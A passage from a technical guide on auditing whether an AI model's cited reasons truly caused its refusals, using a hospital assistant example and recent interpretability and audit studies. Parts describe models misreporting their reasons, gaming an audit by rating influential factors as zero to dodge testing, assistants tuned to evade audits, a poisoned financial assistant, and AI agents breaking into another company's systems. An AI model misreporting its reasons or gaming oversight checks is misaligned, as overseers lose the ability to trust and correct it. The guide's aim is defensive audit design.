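| Answer replaced by the larger count | 0% | 100% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Random change of the same size | 56.7% | 47.5% | 97.9% | 6.7% |

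On the large gaps, editing both weights gave the same scores as substituting the count, 100% and 83.3%. The weight edit kept as many commitments as the original models did on the small gaps, but the substitution lost most of them. The 83.3% score was below 100% because some models mistook a room number for the number of people. The new weights also created a tie between a formal pledge and an ordinary promise that would help two more people, and the models broke ties by choosing whichever workshop came first.

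The weight edit worked because Ji had built the models with a visible weight for each kind of commitment. A general language model has no such labelled weight, and the study leaves open whether anyone could find an equivalent. Ji also tried to train less structured text models on the same choices, but none learned them well enough to test.

The hospital tester faces the same risk after any internal intervention. Suppose ablating a group of neurons makes the model answer the sister. The tester may have disabled the privacy rule, or the model may now answer any question from people on the contact list, or any question from anyone. To tell these possibilities apart, the tester needs calls where they lead to different decisions. If the sister asks for a nurse's home telephone number, the rule against giving out staff numbers still requires a refusal. If the model reads out the number, the ablation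 removed more than the privacy rule, and the changed decision on the original call is poor evidence that those neurons carried that rule.

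## Testing whether an internal feature stands for the cited principle

Suppose the hospital tester finds ten attention heads that the model's refusal to the sister depends on. These heads may not be specific to privacy, even though the model cited the patient's request for it. They could equally serve every rule that requires a refusal, make the model cautious in general, or respond to the word "privacy" wherever it appears.

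A description of a component doesn't show whether it stands for the cited principle. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses automatically written descriptions to count ethics-related neurons in a small Llama model. It treats each description as showing what a neuron's activity is about, and leaves open whether the neuron is responsible for a moral verdict.

### Moral content, any norm or one word

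In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026), models completed phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with words like "justified" or "wrong". This prompt is about morality, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally", so an attention head that changes the answer could be responding to any of the three. Liga, Yu and Magnini designed controls for this problem.

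The researchers wrote minimal pairs of phrases, each with a better and a worse version.

| Kind of pair | Example | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting or mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Another norm (prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence) | Greeting or avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 107 |
| Descriptive, with no conduct to judge | The harvest after a season of steady rain or severe drought | 40 |

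Five annotators rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing which kind each was meant to be. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators chose the intended better version, at least four saw the intended kind of standard, and the ratings of how moral the difference was fit that kind. On a scale from 0 to 3, the mean moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms, so the etiquette and prudence pairs do contrast with the moral ones.

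Each pair appeared both with and without "morally" at the end. A set of heads that responds to moral content should matter more for moral pairs than for pairs about manners. A set that responds to norms of any kind should matter equally for both, and one that responds to the word "morally" should stop mattering when the word is removed.

The researchers tested 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they had already used activation patching on an older set of pairs to pick ten heads that seemed moral. They then patched every head on the new pairs, one at a time, and calculated each head's share of the total effect on each pair. The ten heads' share on moral pairs divided by their share on pairs about other norms was 1.00 (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) without it. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided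 to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful selectivity for moral content.

Even without the word "morally", the heads carried four to five times the share that ten randomly chosen heads did, so the word didn't explain their role either.

With "morally" in the prompt, ablating these heads removed a median of 23% of the models' preference for the better version of a moral pair and 28% for the other norms. On 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark that labels conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, ablating them removed 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads.

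Even "any norm" may be too narrow a description. In 58 extra pairs, something good or bad happened to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, and nobody's conduct was at issue. Without the word "morally", the heads accounted for the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about norms. They seem to contribute to judging whether things are good or bad for people, which includes much more than morality.

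If the hospital's ten heads are like these, ablating them would probably change the model's verdict whatever principle it cited, so the change is not evidence for or against the privacy rule in particular. The heads in the study paid more attention than average to the words that differed between the two versions. A specific principle could still affect the verdict by changing the input to a general mechanism, so the tester also has to examine the earlier step, where the model works out whether the patient has asked for privacy.

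### Controls that change the answer

Several of the study's controls changed its results, and a tester who skips them could easily find a "moral" component that isn't one.

A head can have a larger effect on moral pairs than on neutral ones without specializing in morality. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the older moral pairs than on neutral pairs. That many heads can't all be moral specialists. The answers moved more on the moral pairs, which made the heads' effects larger. Suppose a head moves the answer by 0.04 on a moral pair and 0.02 on a neutral one. If the effects of all heads add up to 0.40 on the moral pair and 0.20 on the neutral one, the head's share is 10% on both. Liga and colleagues therefore compared each head's share of the total effect.

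The control pairs also need the same sentence frame and answer words as the moral pairs. The older neutral pairs differed in both, which made the heads look more specialised than they were.

Testing heads on the pairs used to choose them also exaggerates their specialisation, because some scored well on those pairs by chance. The researchers therefore tested the heads on new pairs, and also chose heads using other norms for comparison. Heads chosen on half of the moral pairs favoured the remaining moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04, and heads chosen on half of the pairs for other norms favoured the rest of those pairs by 1.01. Choosing heads for morality thus produced hardly more specialisation than choosing them for other norms.

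The cue word mattered much more for features found with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a model's hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned set. In one small Llama model, 91 features distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. Their mean activation on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the last word changed from "morally" to "typically". On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the last word became "morally". The pattern held in all 14 sets of features the researchers examined. However, the autoencoders captured little of what changed between the two versions of a pair, so the models may contain moral features that this method missed.

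*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests more directly whether features respond to cue words. The researchers inserted the tokens that most strongly activated each supposed reasoning feature into text without reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45–90% of the features responded at least weakly to the tokens alone.

A moral direction can also influence judgments that have nothing to do with morality. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked models to rate the grammar of sentences from −10 to 10. Qwen2.5-7B gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about someone abandoning their children at a rest stop. Ablating the models' moral direction reduced this confusion, but the researchers did this by reversing the direction's value, because removing it hadn't worked reliably in earlier checks. This is weaker evidence that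 the direction was necessary, since reversing the value might change a model's ratings even if removing it would not.

The table lists these controls for the hospital's ten heads. In each row, the tester copies the heads' output from one version of a call into the run on the other version and checks whether the probability of refusing changes.

| The two versions of the call | If the heads carry the privacy request | If they serve every rule that requires a refusal | If they carry general caution | If they respond to the word "privacy" |
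|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file says the patient "asked for privacy", or has no such line | Moves | Moves | Moves | Moves |
| The patient wants nobody told anything, or doesn't mind who knows | Moves | Moves | Moves | Doesn't move |
| The caller asks for a nurse's home number, or for the ward's number | Doesn't move | Moves | Moves | Doesn't move |
| The caller sounds threatening or friendly, and no rule applies | Doesn't move | Doesn't move | Moves | Doesn't move |
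| The file mentions a "privacy curtain" or a reading lamp | Doesn't move | Doesn't move | Doesn't move | Moves |

Every test in the table except the first, which was used to find the heads, can distinguish between the explanations, provided the model treats the two versions differently. If it refuses both equally often, there is little difference for any head to explain, which is why Liga and colleagues dropped pairs where a model had almost no preference.

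### How much the kind of norm matters

The models in the study could identify which standard applied. Given phrases ending in "is a matter of" and a few examples, they ranked the annotators' standard above the other four for 81–92% of the prompts. A simple classifier could also identify the standard from the output of the ten heads in 83% of cases, but it did just as well with ten random heads. Being able to read a principle from a component is therefore poor evidence that the component uses it.

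To test whether this information affected verdicts, the researchers found the direction in the hidden state associated with moral words. They did this only in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, because of the computing cost. Removing this direction, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, weakened the models' preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2–11%. In seven of the eight models, the effect on other pairs was smaller or absent.

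That effect is real but small compared with what the general heads contribute. A few hundred neurons that distinguished moral pairs from other norms had a similarly small effect, 5–9%, in four Llama models. Some of that may have come from the topic. The researchers wrote "twin" pairs, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. Removing the neurons weakened both judgments about equally, although the models used for annotation had classed only the first as mainly moral.

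These figures are probably a lower bound on how much a specific principle can contribute. Other parts of the network may make up for one missing direction, and the study covered only whether a matter was moral, a much broader category than "the patient asked for privacy". There is no reason to expect these percentages to carry over to a hospital rule written in the prompt.

### Separating the kind of reason from the verdict

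As with the "dog" and "cat" rules, a component may represent the decision instead of the reason for it. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) addressed this with a two-by-two design. Each scenario came with a question about a rule ("Given the social rule that...") and a question about outcomes, and both kinds of question included actions that the benchmark labeled acceptable and actions it labeled unacceptable. Each combination had the same number of questions, so the kind of question did not predict the correct verdict.

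Shi trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the hidden states of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and used the probes' weights as directions. One direction tracked the kind of question (correlations of 0.88 to 0.98, depending on the model) and the other tracked the verdict. Each was almost unrelated to what the other tracked, so the models represent the kind of question and the verdict separately.

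The differences between kinds of question may still be mostly differences in wording. Shi also tested the probe on 32 new items phrased differently from the training templates, and compared it with methods that use only the words.

| Method | Accuracy on the original templates | Accuracy on the new items |
|---|---|---|
| Search for hand-picked keywords | 87.9% | 75.0% |
| Classifier trained on single words | 100% | 50.0% |
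| Classifier trained on word pairs | 100% | 43.8% |
| Probe on the hidden state | 100% | 59.4% |

The probe got 19 of the 32 new items right, and the keyword search got 24. Guessing with a 50% chance on each item would get at least 19 right about 19% of the time, so the probe's result isn't clearly better than chance. The gain over the stronger word-based classifier is 0.094, or three items, not the 0.156 Shi reports, which is the gain over the weaker one. Shi claims only that the models are sensitive to the style of a moral question.

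Steering with the question direction changed verdicts. At one strength, it moved the log-odds of "acceptable" by 1.7 on average, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random directions. In ten conflict scenarios, such as whether to give a scarce drug to the patient first in line or to a child with more years ahead, steering raised accuracy on the rule questions from four to seven out of ten and changed no answers to the outcome questions. Shi takes this as evidence that steering did not simply push all answers towards "acceptable". But Shi also suggests that the model was already confident on the outcome questions, in which case a general push could have produced the same pattern.

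The paper also reports opposite directions for the effect. For rule questions about acceptable actions, it gives an average shift of +2.0 in one place and −1.1 in another, apparently for the same layer and strength, and doesn't explain the difference.

When Shi removed the directions at the same layer, almost nothing changed. The question direction also didn't predict which style of reasoning the model used on neutral prompts (correlation −0.056). The reported p-value of 0.79 implies only about 25 prompts, so the test would have missed a moderate relationship. But a cited principle is a claim about this kind of spontaneous reasoning, and the study found no evidence that the direction is related to it.

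### Able to steer and actually used

Adding a direction to a model's activations can change its verdict even if that direction plays no part in the model's ordinary run. Several studies show that a direction's effect when added can differ greatly from its effect in an ordinary run.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) constructs directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using violations of social norms as a control. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's answers on a moral questionnaire shifted in proportion to how much of the direction was added. The researchers chose the layer in each model that responded best to steering, which favours a high count. The directions also shifted answers about political ideology and other values, so each carried more than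 a single moral concern. The main results come from adding directions, not removing them, so they show that the directions can influence answers but not whether the models depend on them.

Steering a model's moral verdicts with a direction is weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction to reach them. Liga and colleagues built a direction entirely from pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. Adding it shifted moral verdicts in all 14 models, along with verdicts on etiquette and on harvests. If successful steering were enough to show what a model uses, this non-moral direction would count as the source of the models' moral judgments.

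In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found that steering larger models by adding a "pain" direction made them choose harmful options that they almost never chose otherwise.

The strength of the steering is one reason for the gap. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested a different simple language task in each of two models. They gave each model prompts with scrambled examples, then added a steering vector that restored the right answer. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the median difference between the hidden states for scrambled and correct prompts. At full size, they produced 54% and 82% of the effect of copying in the correct run's hidden states at every layer from that point on. Scaled down to the size of that difference, they produced 0.7% and 1.7%.

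Shi checked the size of the steering vector, which was about 14% of the size of the hidden state and kept most values within their usual range. That comparison doesn't show how far the hidden state normally moves when a question changes from rules to outcomes.

However, an intervention at natural size may fail even if the model uses the direction. Shih and colleagues found that copying the real hidden state from a correct run into a single layer also did almost nothing, but copying it at all later layers worked on every prompt. The model may have spread the relevant information over several layers.

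The same paper describes stronger evidence that a model uses an internal value. The researchers trained models to solve puzzles by writing down the current state after each move. They then changed the internal value of one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the altered value in 80% of test cases on one puzzle and 91% on the other. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. Later steps of the computation were therefore using the value as the state of the puzzle.

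A hospital tester could look for the same pattern. Suppose the hidden state moves 2 units along a candidate direction when a privacy request is added to the file. If adding 2 units on a call with no privacy request makes the model refuse, and removing 2 units on the sister's call makes it answer her, the direction is probably part of how the model normally refuses her. If it takes 50 units to produce a refusal, the test is weak evidence about the ordinary decision.

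The tester then changes the rule so that a privacy request means transferring the caller to a nurse. Adding a direction that stands for the request should now produce a transfer, while adding one that stands for refusing will still produce a refusal. Most models should follow this rule more easily than one that requires them to disclose whenever a patient asks for privacy.

### Larger models

The controls comparing moral content with other norms, including the ablations, come from models with at most 14 billion parameters. The balance between moral pairs and other norms looked much the same across this size range. Yu and colleagues steered larger open-weight models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, steered two with 70 and 72 billion.

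Huang and colleagues tracked which ethical theory dominated each of four reasoning steps and tried to steer models towards using one theory throughout. In Qwen2.5-72B, steering widened the accuracy advantage of consistent reasoning over inconsistent reasoning from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points. In Llama-3.3-70B, it turned a 1.3-point advantage into a 0.2-point deficit. The steered models also ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, so steering may not explain all of either change. A probe read the theory best at different layers from those where the researchers estimated steering would work best. Two models are too few to show which result is typical.

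Huang and colleagues could study GPT-5, a closed model, only through its answers. The developer of a closed model could run the same controls, but would also need to test refusals that cite a rule. The four moral studies measured only sentence completions, judgments about scenarios and questionnaire answers. Liga and colleagues also gave instruction-tuned models plain text without their chat format. When the models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B" instead of completing a phrase with a word like "wrong", ablating the ten heads had a larger effect than ablating every random set of heads in only about half of the models. A refusal in a conversation may be closer to that choice than to the completed phrase, so the tester should look for the heads again on real calls before applying any of the results above.

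## Combining the tests into a finding

Each test rules out only some rival explanations for a decision, so a finding about a cited rule usually needs several. The order of the tests matters because some evidence disappears quickly and an easy test sometimes makes a harder one unnecessary.

### The order of the tests

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing evidence against a specified claim, scope and criteria, so the tester writes these down first. The hospital should then copy the calls, instructions, patient records, logs and version numbers before testing anything, because some evidence disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank evidence by how quickly it is lost. The full text that a model received on one call is usually lost unless someone logged it,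 while the model's weights are relatively stable. A provider may also update the model without telling anyone, and a rerun would then test a different model from the one that made the decision.

| What the tester can do | Order of tests |
|---|---|
| Read past decisions | Work out from the written policy which rules covered each case. Then look for cases where the cited rule applied but the system decided otherwise, and for citations of the rule in cases it doesn't cover. |
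| Also edit the cases | After reading past decisions, rerun unchanged cases and run placebo edits. Then run a minimal pair for each condition of the rule, and varied cases across its whole range. |
| Also edit the written rules | After the reruns and placebos, delete the cited rule, then reverse or narrow it. Run the minimal pairs and varied cases last. |
| Also read and change the internals | Read the trace and check its facts against the original records. Run each case with the rule on and off and with the learned score kept and neutralised. Then run the pairs and varied cases, and patch or ablate components last. |

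The rule-deletion test comes before the minimal-pair test because editing a case also changes the system's learned judgment about it. Patching comes last because it needs two runs with different decisions, which the earlier tests supply.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats access to source code, training data and internal test results as separate from access to a model's weights and activations. An auditor may therefore be able to get the rule layer's code and traces from a company that won't share its model. If the cited rule is in that layer, the code and traces are more useful than the weights.

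Deeper access isn't always the best thing to ask for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varying how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a network the auditor could train to analyse the results. More queries and a larger network helped most in estimating how differently small classifiers treated two groups. Access to internals was decisive in catching a developer who had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. By analogy, an auditor who wants a more precise flip rate should ask for more cases, while one who suspects that the hospital altered its evidence needs to see inside the system.

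### From results to conclusions

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusals to show how researchers overstate results. If changing certain numerical values inside a model changes how often it refuses, a researcher can conclude that the intervention affects refusals under the tested conditions, but not that those values are the refusal mechanism. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

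The decision table makes the same distinction for a cited rule. It applies when the effect was larger than the placebo's and the edit changed what the rules require.

| Result | The tester may conclude | The tester may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| All past decisions agree with the rule | The rule fits the decisions | The rule caused any of them |
| The system decided against the rule, and no written exception applied | The rule doesn't always control the outcome | The rule played no part in the disputed decision |
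| Changing the triggering fact reverses the decision | The fact affected the decision | The fact worked through the cited rule |
| Changing the triggering fact reverses nothing, although the system registered the change | Something else was enough in the edited case | The rule played no part in the original case |
| Disabling the rule reverses the decision | The rule was necessary | The system applied the rule's conditions |
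| Disabling the rule reverses nothing | The rule was not necessary | The rule did nothing |
| Only neutralising the learned score, with or without the rule, reverses the decision | The learned judgment produced the decision, and the citation is false | The decision was wrong |
| Only removing both reverses the decision | Either was enough | Which of them acted (the trace may show this) |
| Removing both reverses nothing | Something else was enough, or the neutralising failed | Anything about the rule's part |
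| Changing an internal component reverses the decision | The component affects the decision in the tested cases | The component stands for the rule |

### A worked audit

Suppose the hospital's original assistant, in which either the rule layer or the network can trigger a refusal, now uses a language model to write the reason that callers hear. An auditor randomly samples 100 refusals that cite the consent rule, reruns each one ten times under each of three conditions, and takes the majority decision for each condition. Disabling only the rule changes 30 refusals into answers, neutralising only the learned score changes 20, and doing both changes 95.

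Thirty refusals changed when the rule was turned off. In those cases, neither the learned score nor anything else was enough to cause a refusal, so the rule alone decided them.

In the 20 cases that changed when the score was neutral, the rule was still on but did not stop the disclosure. The learned judgment alone decided these cases, so the citation was false.

Another 45 (95 − 30 − 20) changed only when the auditor removed both the rule and the learned judgment, so either one alone would have been enough to decide them. The remaining 5 (100 − 95) had another cause that was enough by itself.

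The number of true citations again depends on what citing a rule is taken to mean. It is 30 if it means that the caller would have got an answer without the rule, and 75 if it means that the rule was enough reason to refuse the caller. A report that gives only "75% faithful" leaves out which meaning was used.

The arithmetic assumes that whenever the rule or the learned judgment contributes to a refusal, it is enough to cause that refusal on its own. If 10 refusals needed both, those 10 would change when the auditor removed either one, so they would be counted in both the 30 and the 20. The rule alone would then have decided 20 refusals, the learned judgment alone 10, and the two together 10, while either one would have been enough for the other 55. The totals would still be 30, 20 and 95, so the auditor can detect the difference only by comparing results for individual calls.

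The audit also assumes that neutralising the learned score doesn't affect whether the rule recognises the facts it depends on. This fails if the same network tells the rule layer who is calling and the auditor neutralises the score by overwriting the network's internal values. Suppose the learned score alone decided 8 calls, and either the score or the consent rule would have been enough in another 57. If the overwriting stops the consent rule from firing in 12 of those 57, their decisions change and the audit wrongly counts them as false citations. The results for individual calls don't reveal this error, but the traces do, because they show the consent rule firing in the original run and not in the neutralised one. Overriding only the final score avoids the problem.

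### Sampling error and the placebo rate

The 100 refusals are a sample, so the rule's true share may not be 30%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for a yes-or-no rate in a small sample. Here that interval runs from about 22% to 40%. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, for samples under 100 because they were too narrow in nearly all of his simulations.

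Now suppose that disabling an irrelevant parking rule, as a placebo, changes 4 of the same 100 refusals. Some of the 30 changes are therefore probably noise. If θ is the share of refusals that really depended on the consent rule, and 4% of the others change by chance, then:

0.30 = θ + 0.04 × (1 − θ), so θ = 0.26 / 0.96 = 0.27

This is a simple case of the Rogan-Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes for errors by language models that grade answers. The simple case assumes that every refusal that depended on the rule changes when the rule is off. The correction shifts the interval to about 19% to 37%. About 3 of the 30 changes were probably due to chance, but the correction doesn't identify which ones.

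*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) warns that this kind of correction doesn't remove uncertainty about the error rate. Four changes in 100 are compatible with a true placebo rate of about 2% to 10%, so the corrected share could be anywhere from 29% down to 22%, even if the 30% were exact. More placebo runs would narrow this range if the calls resemble the ones under test. The 20 false citations need a separate placebo, such as replacing each learned score with the score from a rerun of the same call.

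If a language model sorts the replies into refusals and answers, its mistakes add error. Arawjo found that even when the model agrees closely with human raters, it isn't safe to run statistics on its raw labels. He recommends having people label a random sample and using their labels to correct the results.

### When the audit changes the reasons

So far the citations have been fixed before the audit begins, but a system that can anticipate the audit may change the reasons it reports.

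*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer a question and then rate from 0 to 1 how much each factor influenced the answer. In a hiring question, the factors might include a candidate's identity, qualifications and lateness. A checker replaces a factor three times, records the share of replacements that change the answer, and penalises the squared difference between that share and the model's rating. The checker can test only some factors, so a natural choice is to test mainly those the model rates as important.

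That choice rewards rating a factor 0 even when it influenced the answer. Suppose replacing a factor changes the answer half the time. With three replacements, the measured share can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but never 1/2, so a truthful rating of 0.5 always receives a penalty when the checker tests it, averaging 0.083. A rating of 0 avoids the penalty because the factor is never tested.

A simulated agent that chose its ratings to maximize its score reported 36.9% of factors as having no influence when they did. A bonus for each reported factor made it exaggerate factors that had no effect. When the chance of a test didn't depend on the ratings, it reported every factor truthfully. Choosing 10% of the tests this way raised truthful reporting to about 98%. Three different scoring formulas gave the same pattern, so the problem came from how factors were chosen for testing, not from the formula.

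The evidence from real models is weaker. When the researchers printed the expected reward beside each option, five commercial models nearly always chose the most profitable report, but this shows little more than an ability to pick the largest number. The models adapted much less when they knew only how the checker selected factors. Over repeated rounds with feedback, they shifted in the predicted direction.

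The same incentive could apply to whole refusals. If the hospital announces that it will test refusals that cite the consent rule, and the vendor tunes the assistant on the audit scores, the assistant may learn to say only "I can't help with that". The auditor should therefore draw part of the sample at random from all refusals, regardless of the stated reason. The hospital can safely announce this method, because changing the stated reason doesn't affect whether a refusal is drawn at random, but it should keep the test calls secret, because the vendor could tune the assistant to pass them.

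Sampling all refusals also lets evaluators compare those that cite a rule with those that cite something else. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) splits its flip rates by the reason the model gave before the edit. If disabling the consent rule changes 30% of refusals that cite it and 30% of refusals that cite something else, the citation doesn't help identify which refusals depended on the rule.

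### Wording the finding

A finding about one decision should describe the reruns of that decision. For one of the 30 callers, the auditor could write:

> "The assistant refused this call in 20 of 20 runs with the consent rule on, 1 of 20 with it off, and 20 of 20 with the parking rule off. The consent rule was necessary for this refusal."

For one of the 45, the wording has to change:

> The consent rule and the learned judgment were each enough to produce this refusal, so the assistant would have refused this caller even without the rule. The trace shows that both were active.

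If the provider has replaced the model, nobody can rerun the call. The auditor can say only that the rule was necessary in about 27% of similar refusals, which is not a finding about this caller. Using only calls that closely resemble the disputed one may help. *Causes of Effects* (2021) notes that restricting a population by relevant characteristics normally narrows the bounds on such probabilities.

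A finding about a class of decisions needs the population, the version, the sampling method and the interval:

> "We randomly sampled 100 of the refusals in which version 4.2 cited the consent rule between July and September. We estimate that the rule was necessary for 27% of all such refusals (95% interval 19% to 37%, treating the 4% placebo rate as exact)."

If the auditor had picked calls because they seemed likely to change, the figure would describe only those calls. The flip rates in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* have the same limit because the researchers chose cases for their diagnostic sensitivity.

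For the system as a whole, this audit supports only a negative finding:

> "Version 4.2 sometimes cites the consent rule for refusals that the rule did not produce."

A few clear cases, confirmed by their traces, are enough for that. The broader claim that the assistant reports its reasons faithfully would need similar audits of its other rules, across the kinds of calls it receives, and new audits whenever the hospital changes the model or the rules.

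An auditor should also grade each claim by how much access to the system the auditor had when making it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces this to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm that uses the model reconstructs events from its logs with medium confidence, and an outside regulator who sees only the outputs reaches a low-confidence conclusion. They describe their method as a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated on a collection of real investigations.

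### What an auditor should demand

An auditor who reviews someone else's tests should ask for the material behind the summary:

- The full text of both versions of every minimal pair, the decision that the rules required in each, and evidence that the tester worked this out before running them.
- Placebo results on the same cases, with edits of the same size, and the results of plain reruns.
- The trace of each original decision from normal operation, the traces of the reruns, and the version of the system that produced them.
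- Every test that failed, including edits that changed nothing, pairs that reviewers rejected and analyses that the tester abandoned.

Failed tests matter most when the summary looks clean. If a vendor disabled the consent rule in eight ways and reports only the one that produced 30 changes, the interval of 22% to 40% means very little.

The auditor should also report what the company withheld. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.
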